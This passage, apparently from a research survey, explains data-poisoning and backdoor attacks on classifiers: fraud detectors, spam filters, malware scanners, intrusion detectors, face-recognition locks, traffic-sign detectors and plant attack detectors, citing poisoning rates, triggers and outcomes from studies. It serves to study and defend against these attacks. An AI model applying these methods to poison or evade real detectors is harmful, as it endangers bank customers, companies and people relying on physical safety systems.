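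The attacker would have stolen some of the money by evasion alone, but it is unclear how much, because Paladini and colleagues did not repeat the thefts against a detector that never retrained. Weekly retraining mostly gave the same results as retraining every two weeks. The exception was the neural network, from which an attacker with full knowledge stole almost twice as much with weekly retraining. Two of the detectors also compared each transfer with the customer's average over the past month, which rises after every accepted theft even if the model stays the same.

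Another reason the simulation probably overstates the thefts is that it protects a victim only when the detector flags a transfer, so nobody complains for two months. Victims lost almost 11,700 euros each on average when the detector was a support vector machine, and many real customers would have called the bank long before losing that much.

### Teaching the detector with invented frauds

In Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure, the bank takes a real transfer, keeps its amount and time, and changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection so that it resembles a theft by someone imitating the customer. If the current detector does not flag this invented fraud, the bank adds it to the training data, labeled as fraud, and retrains the detector.

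The countermeasure worked best against the first attempted theft from each victim. Once a theft had succeeded, the detector was already poisoned and later thefts were harder to stop. In one test of the random forest with the added anomaly detector, attackers stole 32% more money with the countermeasure than without it. The countermeasure also needs a trusted set of past transfers to start from, and it increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector.

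Looking for unusual records in the training data brought no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the thefts to look ordinary.

### When fewer false alarms are a bad sign

*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), a study of disguised fraudsters in networks, shows that a bank with a poisoned detector can get fewer complaints from customers. The researchers mixed known frauds into the records their detector treated as legitimate, then used those records both to train it and to set its threshold.

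When the records from XBlock, a collection of blockchain data, were clean, the detector caught 80.5% of the fraudsters who disguised their links to others. When the records contained 10% fraud, it caught only 39%. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 4.6% to 2.7%, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The hidden frauds probably had high scores and raised the threshold, so the detector flagged fewer people, both fraudulent and legitimate.

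The result did not hold in every test. Detection did not suffer when fraud made up 0.8% of the records, its natural share. On a second dataset, from Reddit, even 10% fraud did no harm. The detector also still caught at least 92% of three other kinds of attack on both datasets. Specially designed poison might have done more damage than the copies of existing frauds that the researchers used.

### Paying for orders to fool a shop

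Customers of an online shop can influence labels directly. *Data poisoning in action*, by the security company F-Secure, considers a shop whose model predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. An attacker first places orders and pays for them, so that the model learns to trust orders with those details, and then places more without paying. Paying late or contacting customer support can also change an old order's label from fraudulent to legitimate.

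The demonstration used 200 generated records with two features each. To change the model's answer for one chosen case, the attacker needed 21 poison records (about 10% of the training set) with logistic regression and 12 (about 6%) with a support vector machine. This is a targeted attack because it needs no trigger, although F-Secure calls it a backdoor.

An availability attack with 100 poison records cut the support vector machine's accuracy from 95% to 81.5%. The simpler model's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53% according to F-Secure, or 56% according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, which describes the same demonstration. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The more flexible model lost less accuracy overall but was easier to fool about one order. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that larger models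 were more vulnerable to attacks on a group. The dataset is far too small to show how many orders an attack on a real shop would take.

### Why random wrong labels do so much damage

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report that flipping 5% of the labels in a dataset of insurance claims reduced a random forest's accuracy by up to 22%. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street*, the share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%.

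When fraud is rare, flipping even a small share of labels at random can make most of the fraud labels wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 1 million payments are fraudulent. Flipping 5% of the labels would mark 50 frauds as legitimate and 49,950 legitimate payments as fraud. Only 950 of the 50,900 payments labelled as fraud, less than 2%, would then be real frauds. No customer could change that many labels, but a faulty import or an insider with access to the database might.

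### Who pays for a missed fraud?

The loss from a missed fraud falls on the customer or the bank, depending on local rules and on how the thief got the money. Banks commonly have to refund payments that the customer never authorised, such as the thefts in the Italian simulation. A customer may have less protection if a fraudster tricked her into sending the money herself. Poisoning could also weaken her claim, because the bank may conclude from the payment's low risk score that it was typical of her. At an online shop, the merchant loses the goods.

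Missed laundering may cost the bank nothing at first. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how a compromised AI supplier could affect banks, considers the systems that rank laundering alerts for investigators. If the ranking gets worse without anyone noticing, launderers go undetected for longer, and the bank may later face penalties under the US Bank Secrecy Act. Meanwhile, the harm falls on the people whom the criminals robbed or exploited to get the money.

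Overall accuracy would hardly reveal either problem, as with the 6% lender. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that starts to miss every fraud loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

### How a small rise in false alarms blocks thousands

Poisoning can also make a detector block good payments. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 payments from a bank's customers, of which 10 are frauds. A competitor arranges another 90 payments and has the buyers report them all as unauthorised. About 1% of the payments to this shop are now labelled as fraud, ten times the previous share, so a model that uses the recipient as an input will rate payments from the shop's honest customers as riskier.

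Because fraud is rare, even a slightly more suspicious detector blocks many more people. Let π be the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the share of frauds that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate. Then:

$$\frac{\text{good payments blocked}}{\text{frauds caught}} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{r\pi}$$

With 1 million payments, 1 fraud in 1,000 and a detector that catches 90% of frauds, this gives:

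| False-positive rate | Good payments blocked | Frauds caught | Share of blocked payments that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.2% | 1,998 | 900 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 900 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |

If poisoning raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the detector blocks five times as many good payments, almost 4,000 more, but its accuracy falls only from 99.89% to 99.49%. A defence can do similar damage. If the false-positive rate starts at 0.5%, Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure would block between about 670 and 4,130 more good payments.

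People often confuse the first and last columns. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) repeats a figure of more than 95% false positives for rule-based laundering systems. This almost certainly means that 95% of alerts are false, not that the systems flag 95% of honest customers. In the example above, a false-positive rate of 1.7% would make 95% of alerts false.

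Even before any attack, the detectors in the Italian study flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of legitimate transfers, or roughly 7,400 to 15,700 over the two months of test data. Paladini and colleagues had chosen the detectors using a measure that weighted a missed fraud roughly a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm, reasoning that missed frauds cost the bank more. The measure doesn't account for harm to customers from false alarms.

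### What a wrongly frozen account does

A customer whose payment is blocked may only have to confirm it by text message. A frozen account is much worse, because a customer who can't reach her wages may miss her rent or be unable to buy food. Getting the money back later doesn't undo a late fee or a lost flat. A freeze is hardest on customers with one account and no savings, since those with savings at another bank may barely notice it.

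*TRACK* (2026), which proposes a money-laundering detector, warns that false positives may subject legitimate customers to needless investigation or account restrictions. It recommends that analysts use the model's output to support their reviews, not as proof of wrongdoing. The warning concerns false alarms in general, but it also applies when poisoned data leads a bank to freeze a legitimate customer's account.

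A customer whose account is wrongly frozen may find it harder to contest the freeze than a refused borrower would to contest the refusal, because many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspected money laundering. An investigator could clear her by checking where the money came from, if the bank has enough staff. An attacker who causes more false alarms makes each customer wait longer for that check, and may also hide real laundering among the cases awaiting review.

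False alarms can become training data too. If a customer gives up on a blocked payment and the bank records it as fraud without asking her, the next model learns to treat payments like hers as fraudulent.

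## How does poisoning make spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors fail?

Spam filters and malware scanners are easier for an attacker to reach than a bank's fraud detector, which can only be poisoned by making payments or placing orders. Anyone can send an email, and security companies train their scanners partly on files that anyone can upload. These companies also retrain their scanners often. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malicious files a day, too many to check by hand.

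A poisoned security classifier can block something harmless or admit something hostile. A company might poison a spam filter to block a rival's emails, while a malware author might poison a scanner to let malicious files through.

### Blocking good mail without a single wrong label

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It then combines the scores of an email's most informative words to label the email as legitimate, spam or unsure.

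An attacker sends emails that each contain an entire English dictionary. This is a clean-label attack, because the emails are junk and the label "spam" is correct. But after the next retraining, the filter treats every word in them as a slightly stronger sign of spam, including words people use in ordinary mail.

A simplified version of the score shows which words change most. Divide the share of spam that contains a word by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A score near 0 then points to legitimate mail and a score near 1 to spam. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 emails of each kind, and the attacker adds 101 dictionary emails:

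| Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The poisoning harms the spam filter mainly by changing the scores of rarer words, such as the vocabulary of a trade, which used to be good evidence that an email was genuine. The scores of very common words barely change.

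Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. Adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 others, about 1% of the training set, made the filter so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. A list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings.

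The attack was larger than it looks from the 1% figure. At 2%, the attack emails contained between six and seven times as many words as all the other mail together. A limit on message length would force the attacker to spread the words over many more emails.

Users who lose too much legitimate mail will probably switch the filter off, and then all the spam reaches them. A spammer can therefore benefit from an attack that makes the filter block legitimate mail.

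The targeted version is harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam filled with words that the bid will probably contain, such as the competitor's name and products. The researchers tried this on 20 emails, each against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed about half of an email's words, 100 attack emails were enough to get it misclassified 32% of the time. With 300 attack emails, guessing only 30% of the words changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.)

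Nelson and colleagues also tested a defense that rejects any training email found to make the filter worse at sorting past mail. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary email but could not pick out the targeted ones, because those make the filter worse at sorting an email that has not yet arrived.

### Holding up a rival's mail

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes a similar attack that the security company later ran on one of its own products. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails while Kaspersky's other spam filters update their rules. It examines only technical details in an email's header, which vary with the sender's mail program. Its labels come from the verdicts of the company's main spam engine, which analyzes more of the email.

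The spam engine and DeepQuarantine examine different parts of an email, which an attacker can exploit. If an email imitates the header of a rival company's mail but contains obvious advertising, the spam engine will label it spam, and DeepQuarantine will link that label to the rival's header.

In the first experiment, poison records had to exceed 5% of the data before DeepQuarantine strongly favoured quarantining the rival's mail. If Kaspersky trained on 100 million emails, the attacker would have to send 5 million, which the company expects its monitoring would detect. A backdoor triggered by a date needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 emails, to make the model rate the rival's mail as suspicious on that day.

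Neither attack visibly changed the model's precision (the share of messages it flagged that were spam) or its recall (the share of spam it flagged). Comparing the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail exposed most of the attacks. But when the researchers set the trigger to a date one year ahead, none of the tests showed anything unusual.

Poisoning DeepQuarantine alone would mostly delay emails, because the main filters rescan each quarantined email and deliver it if they find nothing wrong. A day's delay can be enough to lose a bid, but the article's warning that an attacker could cut off a company's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers seems too strong. Kaspersky's researchers also placed the poison directly in the data, so they did not test whether 100,000 suspicious emails would get past the monitoring.

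### Getting harmless apps labelled as malware

Many malware scanners learn from the verdicts of other scanners. A common source is VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through more than 70 antivirus engines. People who build training sets typically label a file malicious if enough engines flag it. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed how an attacker could use this system to get harmless Android apps labelled as malware. They call this attack label spoofing.

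Antivirus engines often search for fragments found in earlier malware. Lan and colleagues inserted such a fragment into harmless apps without changing what the apps do. The engines correctly detect the fragment but wrongly label the whole app as malware. The machine-learning models in the study do not use the part of the app that holds the fragment, so the altered app has the same features as the original but the opposite label. The attacker can therefore flip labels without access to anyone's database.

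The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. At least one engine flagged each app, and on average 13 of the 62 engines did (the paper's introduction gives 20). To check whether taking apart and reassembling an app was enough to trigger a flag, they did this to 20,284 harmless apps without adding a fragment, and no engine flagged any of them. They then had VirusTotal delete the 160 files.

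The researchers simulated poisoning a malware scanner, because poisoning a real one would have meant contaminating public data. They used about 41,000 apps from 2022 and 2023, half of them malware, and trained five models on 80% of the apps. They tried to make each model flag TikTok by adding slightly different copies of it, all labelled as malware, to the training set. Five copies made up 0.015% of that set.

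The table shows how often the attack succeeded in ten repetitions. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged either 1% or 0.1% of harmless apps.

| Model | 5 copies, 1% false positives | 5 copies, 0.1% false positives | 100 copies, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
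| Random forest, order of function calls | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Random forest, network of function calls | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The threshold mattered more than the number of copies for the linear model, which never flagged TikTok at the stricter setting, even with 1,000 copies. Few people would keep a scanner that flags one harmless app in every hundred, so the results at 0.1% are probably more relevant to commercial products. At that setting, five copies failed completely against two of the five models.

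TikTok was also the only target. An antivirus company could exempt well-known apps by checking the developer's digital signature, which the altered copies can't carry. A new app from a small developer is less likely to be exempted.

Lan and colleagues stress in the 2026 journal version that the attack leaves the antivirus engines unchanged. It harms only models trained on the engines' labels, so its reach depends on how many companies use those labels for training without checking them. Poisoning attempts on VirusTotal have also occurred outside research.

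### How false alarms turn into missed malware

Label spoofing can also let malware through. Training a model on many harmless apps labeled as malware makes it give other harmless apps higher malware scores. The scanner's operator can then keep the detection threshold and accept more false alarms, or raise it and miss more malware.

Lan and colleagues measured how poisoning affects both false alarms and missed malware by labeling randomly chosen harmless apps as malware. When these apps made up 20% of the training set, the boosted-tree model had to flag 3% of harmless apps, up from 0.6%, to catch 95% of malware. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 91.3% of malware, down from 96.5%.

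At that setting, 1% poison lowered no model's catch rate by more than two percentage points. With 10% poison, the neural network's catch rate fell from 90.3% to 56.6% and the linear model's from 92.4% to 74.6%, while the other three models' rates fell by 2 to 2.5 points.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of malware the neural network caught from 54.9% to 43.3%. But its results varied by a similar amount between repetitions, so the size of this drop is uncertain. To poison 10% of the data, an attacker would have to get almost 3,300 altered apps into the victim's training set, compared with five for the attack on TikTok.

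### Backdoors in malware scanners

A malware author gains more from a backdoor than from generally damaging the scanner, because a scanner with a backdoor still catches other malware and the company has no reason to replace it. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that a clean-label attack can plant such a backdoor.

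An attacker can choose a trigger, a combination of file properties that is unusual or mostly occurs in harmless files. The attacker adds it to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform where security companies collect training data. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs harmless. The next scanner trained on them learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence that a file is harmless, and the attacker then adds the same trigger to malware to get it past the scanner.

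Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. The training set held 600,000 programs, so a poisoning rate of 1% meant altering 6,000. When the attacker could set any eight features freely, the strongest attack made a boosted-tree model miss more than 97% of the triggered malware it had previously caught. With only 0.25% poison, the model missed more than half.

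Real files allow far fewer changes. Most EMBER features are condensed summaries, and it is hard for an attacker to build a program that produces a chosen summary. Other features depend on each other, so changing one also changes the rest. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features they could set independently in a working program. Attacks limited to these features, still with 1% of the training data poisoned, left the models catching between 41% and 85% of the malware carrying the trigger.

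The versions of the attack that blended in best with harmless files were the weakest, and the scanner still caught about 85% of the malware carrying the trigger. Adding the trigger could break the malware too. Of the malicious programs that the researchers successfully altered, about a third no longer did anything malicious in a test environment. The attacker must also know which features the scanner uses, although Severi and colleagues could design effective triggers without access to the scanner.

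Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so they designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits that an author's own programs already share. If other authors copy the trigger, the scanner should still catch most of their programs. This makes the backdoor harder to detect. A tool that inspects finished models for backdoors could usually detect the attack by Severi and colleagues (AUC 0.919), but did little better than guessing against this one.

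Yang and colleagues used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016 and altered only 0.1% of the training data, about 100 harmless apps. The table compares the share of malware containing the trigger that the models missed in the two studies, counting only malware that a clean model would have caught.

| Study | Poisoning rate | Missed when the attacker edits features directly | Missed when the attacker is limited to real files |
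|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, Windows programs | 1% | More than 97% in the strongest attack on boosted trees | 15% to 59% |
| Yang and colleagues, one malware family at a time | 0.1% | 74% to 98% | 79% to 93% |

The second attack held up better in real files, probably because Yang and colleagues found many more usable changes. With pieces of working code from harmless apps, they could produce 2,171 of the model's 10,000 features. But they tested real code on only three malware families, and their attacker normally had the full training set and a copy of the model's design. With a tenth of the training data, the attack hid 95% of one family but only 49% of another.

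These experiments split old data at random, so the training and test files came from the same period. A real attacker has to plant the backdoor before releasing the malware, and the scanner's training data may have changed by then.

### Malware filed as harmless

How the defender labels a poison record can determine whether it does any damage. In EMBER, a program counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, while Yang and colleagues required four for their Android collection. The apps that Lan and colleagues uploaded, with about 13 detections each, would have entered the Android collection as malware but would not have met EMBER's threshold. However, a high threshold can also exclude new malware, because few engines recognise it at first.

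Dolejš and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which malware enters the training data labeled as harmless. The defender's pipeline continuously takes in new Windows files, labels them automatically and retrains a boosted-tree model. The attacker doesn't have the defender's data or model but knows roughly which features it uses, a setting the study calls "gray-box". The attacker trains a substitute scanner on public data, then adds material from harmless programs to real malware, without breaking it, until the substitute is more likely to classify it as harmless.

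The table shows the defender's model before the attack and after it had trained on altered malware labelled as harmless.

| | No poison | Light alteration, 2.85% poison | Heavy alteration, 6.73% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 94.7% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless files flagged | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Decision threshold | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The lightly altered files did more damage with fewer than half as many poison records. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that these files lie closer to the model's boundary between malicious and harmless. The number of malicious files missed rose from 53 to 140 per 1,000.

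Yet the AUC hardly changed, so the model still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. The threshold had moved, which also reduced false alarms from 32 to 9 per 1,000 harmless files. Hidden frauds had a similar effect on the detector trained on blockchain data, which flagged fewer people, both fraudulent and honest. The defender could therefore probably recover most of the lost detections by resetting the threshold using files whose labels it trusts, though the study did not test this.

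Dolejš and colleagues assumed that samples would be mislabelled. When they repeated the test with correct labels, the model's performance stayed stable. Their result shows what happens if a labelling system fails, but not how often one would fail. Lan and colleagues did obtain false labels from VirusTotal, but they only simulated the poisoning. Neither study carried out a complete attack on a working scanner.

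The test by Dolejš and colleagues was also preliminary, with 12,500 files and one round of poisoning. They added a filter of three models, which accepted a file for training only if all three agreed. The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily altered files, but those had done little harm, and it also rejected 15.5% of the clean data.

### Hiding an intruder in network traffic

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Many systems do this without reading the content of the traffic. They summarise each connection, or flow, with figures such as its duration, the number of packets and the time between them, and a model classifies the flow from those figures.

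Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a flow-based intrusion detector. They trained the detector, a neural network with five hidden layers, on 80% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow. They changed a single feature as the trigger, aiming to make the model classify hostile flows as harmless. They tested poisoning rates from 0.0005% to 1% on four kinds of attack, including password guessing and floods of traffic that overload a server.

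Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, which would be 100 records in a set of 10 million flows, was enough to create a highly effective backdoor without reducing the model's performance on clean traffic. Backdoors that used features measuring the time between packets worked almost perfectly at the lowest poisoning rates, while those that used features counting packets per second needed far more poisoned data.

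These rates are much lower than in the malware studies, but the attacker's task was also easier. Spelter and colleagues changed numbers in a finished dataset, whereas a real intruder has to send traffic that produces those numbers. The intruder also can't fully control timing, because it depends on how busy the network is. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) comes closer to a real attack by changing the packets themselves, and reports success when the attacker controls a single device's traffic.

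An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that researchers consider intrusion detectors hard to backdoor, and suggests two ways to do it. An attacker could publish a poisoned copy of a popular dataset, or infiltrate or bribe a company that labels data for others. A company that trains only on its own traffic and labels it in-house would prevent both.

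### What happens after the wrong verdict

A malicious file that gets past a scanner does no harm until someone opens it, and even then it may need further access before it can steal data or lock a company's files. Severi and colleagues describe malware classifiers as one layer among several, and Yang and colleagues describe them as a first line of defence that passes difficult cases on for slower analysis.

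Suppose a scanner misses 5% of malicious email attachments, and a second program, which watches what files do when they run, misses 20% of those. Of 1,000 malicious attachments, 50 get past the scanner and 10 get past both. Now suppose a backdoor makes the scanner miss 60% of one criminal group's attachments. If that group sends 1,000, then 600 get past the scanner. The second program still stops 480 of those, but 120 get past both, twelve times as many as before.

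As with a lender's second credit model, this works only if the two programs make different mistakes. A program that monitors behaviour probably will make different ones, because a trigger in the file's structure doesn't change what the malware does.

Missed intrusions tend to cause damage slowly. If the detector classifies an intruder's traffic as harmless, analysts receive no alert, and the intruder has more time to look for valuable data. The company may still discover the intrusion in another way, such as from an unusual login or a customer's complaint.

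Wrongly blocking a file can cause immediate harm, because the security product itself does the damage. Suppose a poisoned scanner mistakes part of a company's payroll software for malware and deletes it from 2,000 computers. Payroll stops that day, without further action by the attacker. Other security controls don't help, because they look for attacks that the scanner missed.

How long the interruption lasts depends on what the scanner did with the file. A quarantined file is easy to restore once someone recognises the mistake. If the scanner has removed part of the operating system, the computers may no longer start, and technicians may have to repair them one at a time. A company can limit the damage by installing each new model on a few computers first, although this would not work if the trigger were tied to a later date.

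Blocked email is easier to recover but also easier to overlook. Nelson and colleagues point out that people rarely look in their spam folders, so a customer may find a bid only after awarding the contract, and the bidder may never learn that the email was blocked.

False alarms also harm app developers who have no connection with the scanner. Lan and colleagues expect users to avoid a flagged app until the alarm is resolved, so its developer loses downloads and reputation. Like the refused loan applicant, the developer has done nothing wrong and can't see the training data. But a developer can at least discover the error by scanning the app, and can ask the antivirus company to correct it.

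## When does a poisoned classifier endanger people physically?

A poisoned classifier endangers people physically only when a lock, vehicle, alarm or guard acts on its wrong label, someone is in harm's way, and no independent check intervenes in time. A poisoned malware scanner can stop a company's payroll, but it rarely causes serious injury.

Lenders can reconsider a refusal the next day, but a driver has far less time to respond when a car misreads a stop sign. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to react, and another 14 metres under hard braking, so the driver has to notice the error at least 35 metres before the junction.

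Like a lender's second credit model, the guard's check must be independent. A guard may catch the model's mistake by comparing the visitor's face with a staff photo, but will repeat it by looking only at the name on the screen.

### Opening a door with a pair of glasses

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical company that replaces staff badges with face recognition. An insider slips a few photographs into the training data to plant a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses. Anyone wearing the glasses can then pass as an employee with access to most rooms.

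The attacker in the study knew nothing about the model or the other training data, which contained about 600,000 photographs. Each poison record was a photograph of a face with the glasses digitally added, labelled with the target employee's name. With 57 poison records, about 0.01% of the training set, the attack worked around 90% of the time on edited test images. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, close to the clean model's 97.8%.

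In one version, the researchers made the glasses almost transparent in the training images so that a person checking the file would hardly notice them. With 57 records, purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but a large pair with black frames worked only 7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model learns sunglasses more easily because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 records, every pair worked more than 90% of the time.

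For a physical test, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles in real sunglasses and in reading glasses. They tested each person on a model trained with photographs of the other four, plus edited images, so the model had never seen the tested face. With the sunglasses, 40 poison records were enough to make every photograph of two people pass as the target. For the other three, some photographs still failed after 200 records.

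The reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned records, at least one of each person's five photographs fooled the classifier. An intruder at a door can turn their head and try again, so one good angle may be enough unless the system locks them out after a few failures. The study used only five photographs per person for each pair of glasses and did not test the attack on a working lock.

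Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no glasses. They added five variations of one person's photograph under another person's name, much as Alparslan copied loan applicants with the wrong label. The model then identified the first person as the second in all ten repetitions.

### Who could poison a face recognition lock?

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoor attacks through training data "far from feasible", because attackers usually don't know the system and can't alter the data behind a pretrained model. This objection is serious because a building owner often buys a finished model and only adds reference photographs of staff, without training anything. An attacker would then have to reach the supplier or a dataset it uses.

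If the owner retrains part of a bought model, the attack is harder but still possible. Chen and colleagues tried it on a model whose first 37 layers were trained on clean data and only the last layer on poisoned data. It then took 230 poison records for the purple sunglasses to work 93% of the time.

Later research has widened the range of triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes a new collection of face photographs with everyday objects as triggers, which the researchers built because no suitable public dataset existed. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) adds hats and subtle makeup. It also notes that face recognition now checks identities on phones, in smart homes and at Australia's automated border gates.

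A security team that suspects a backdoor can try to work out the trigger from the model. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, developed a method whose five best guesses included the right object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simple trial and error. A guard told to watch for the method's five guesses would still be looking for the wrong objects about a quarter of the time.

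Many face recognition systems first check whether the camera sees a live person or a photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) shows that an attacker could poison this check instead of the recognition model. The attacker could then pass the check with a photograph of an employee, whom the recognition model would correctly identify.

Even a sound liveness check does not stop an intruder in trigger glasses, because the intruder is a live person. A card or PIN would be a more useful second check because it doesn't depend on the camera. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who gets in and who is inside. A thief in an empty office may only take laptops, but a violent former partner who gets into a block of flats may kill someone.

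### From a misread sign to a crash

*BadNets* (2017) reports an early backdoor experiment on road signs. It assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train a model, and that this company is the attacker and controls both the data and the training procedure. The researchers trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs to sort them into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a sticky note, placed on the sign.

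| Trigger | Stop signs with trigger labelled as speed limits | Average accuracy without trigger | Accuracy on speed-limit signs without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Average accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 in the model with the bomb trigger.

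The researchers' only physical test used one real stop sign near their office. They stuck a yellow note on the sign and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign in the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were nearby and removed the note afterwards.

Retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The researchers retrained the last layers of a poisoned model on clean images of Swedish signs, as a company might do with a downloaded model. The retrained model's accuracy fell 13.3 points, from 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs to 61.6% on signs carrying the trigger. A clean model retrained in the same way lost only 2.5 points.

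These percentages are not crash rates, because a moving car takes many images of the same sign. Even the clean model misclassified about one stop sign in ten, but if the errors were independent, it would misread three images in a row only once in a thousand times. A sticker removes this protection because it appears in every image, so the error can persist until the car reaches the junction.

To hit someone, the car would also have to lack a map that shows the stop sign, or fail to use that map. It would then have to enter the junction while someone was crossing and fail to brake. A radar or laser sensor may detect the person even if the camera has misread the sign, and a human driver may brake.

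Backdoors that hide the person or obstacle are more dangerous, because the car may never try to brake. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a detector mislabel or overlook an object. It criticises earlier attacks for unrealistic assumptions and a lack of physical testing, and reports that its own attack carries over better from synthetic images to physical objects. However, the attack adds a penalty during training whenever the model recognises an object that carries the trigger, so the attacker seems to need control of the training procedure. A dishonest supplier would have that control, but someone who can only contribute images would not.

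*FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger on traffic signs, describes practical problems with earlier attacks. Triggers designed for digital images often fail outdoors. Physical ones, such as stickers and traffic cones, affect every passing vehicle, and the attacker has to come back to remove them. An attacker who used a sticker to harm one driver would therefore endanger everyone who passed in a car with the same model, and would give investigators more incidents to connect.

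To measure the danger to road users, a test would have to run the poisoned detector with the car's other sensors, planning software and brakes, and record how often the car failed to stop. An experiment that measures only the detector's labels can't show whether the rest of the car would have prevented a crash.

### How a plant's detector learns to ignore an overflow

In a water treatment plant, a controller reads the sensors and operates pumps and valves. An attacker who takes over the level sensor in a full tank can make it report that the tank is nearly empty. The controller then keeps water flowing in until the tank overflows. A separate attack detector should flag that the reported level doesn't fit the other readings, but an attacker can poison the detector's training data first.

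Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then tries to reconstruct them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm if

$$\min_{k}\;\max_{i}\;\left|\hat{y}_{k,i} - y_{k,i}\right| > \tau$$

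Here $y_{k,i}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at moment $k$, $\hat{y}_{k,i}$ is the reconstruction, and $\tau$ is the threshold. At each moment, the detector finds the largest gap between any sensor's reading and its reconstruction. It then takes the smallest of these gaps over the last few moments, so a brief spike doesn't set off an alarm.

Plants change over time, so operators retrain the detector on recent readings that raised no alarm. Suppose the detector expects a water level of 800 mm at a certain point in the plant's cycle and raises an alarm if the reading differs by more than 50 mm. An attacker can then report 755 mm without raising an alarm. If retraining lowers the expected level to 755 mm, the attacker can next report 710 mm, and by the fifth round the detector accepts 575 mm. The thief who raised a customer's transfer limit with a series of small thefts used the same method.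 Retraining would probably move a real detector's expected level only part of the way towards the false reading each time, so the attacker would need more rounds.

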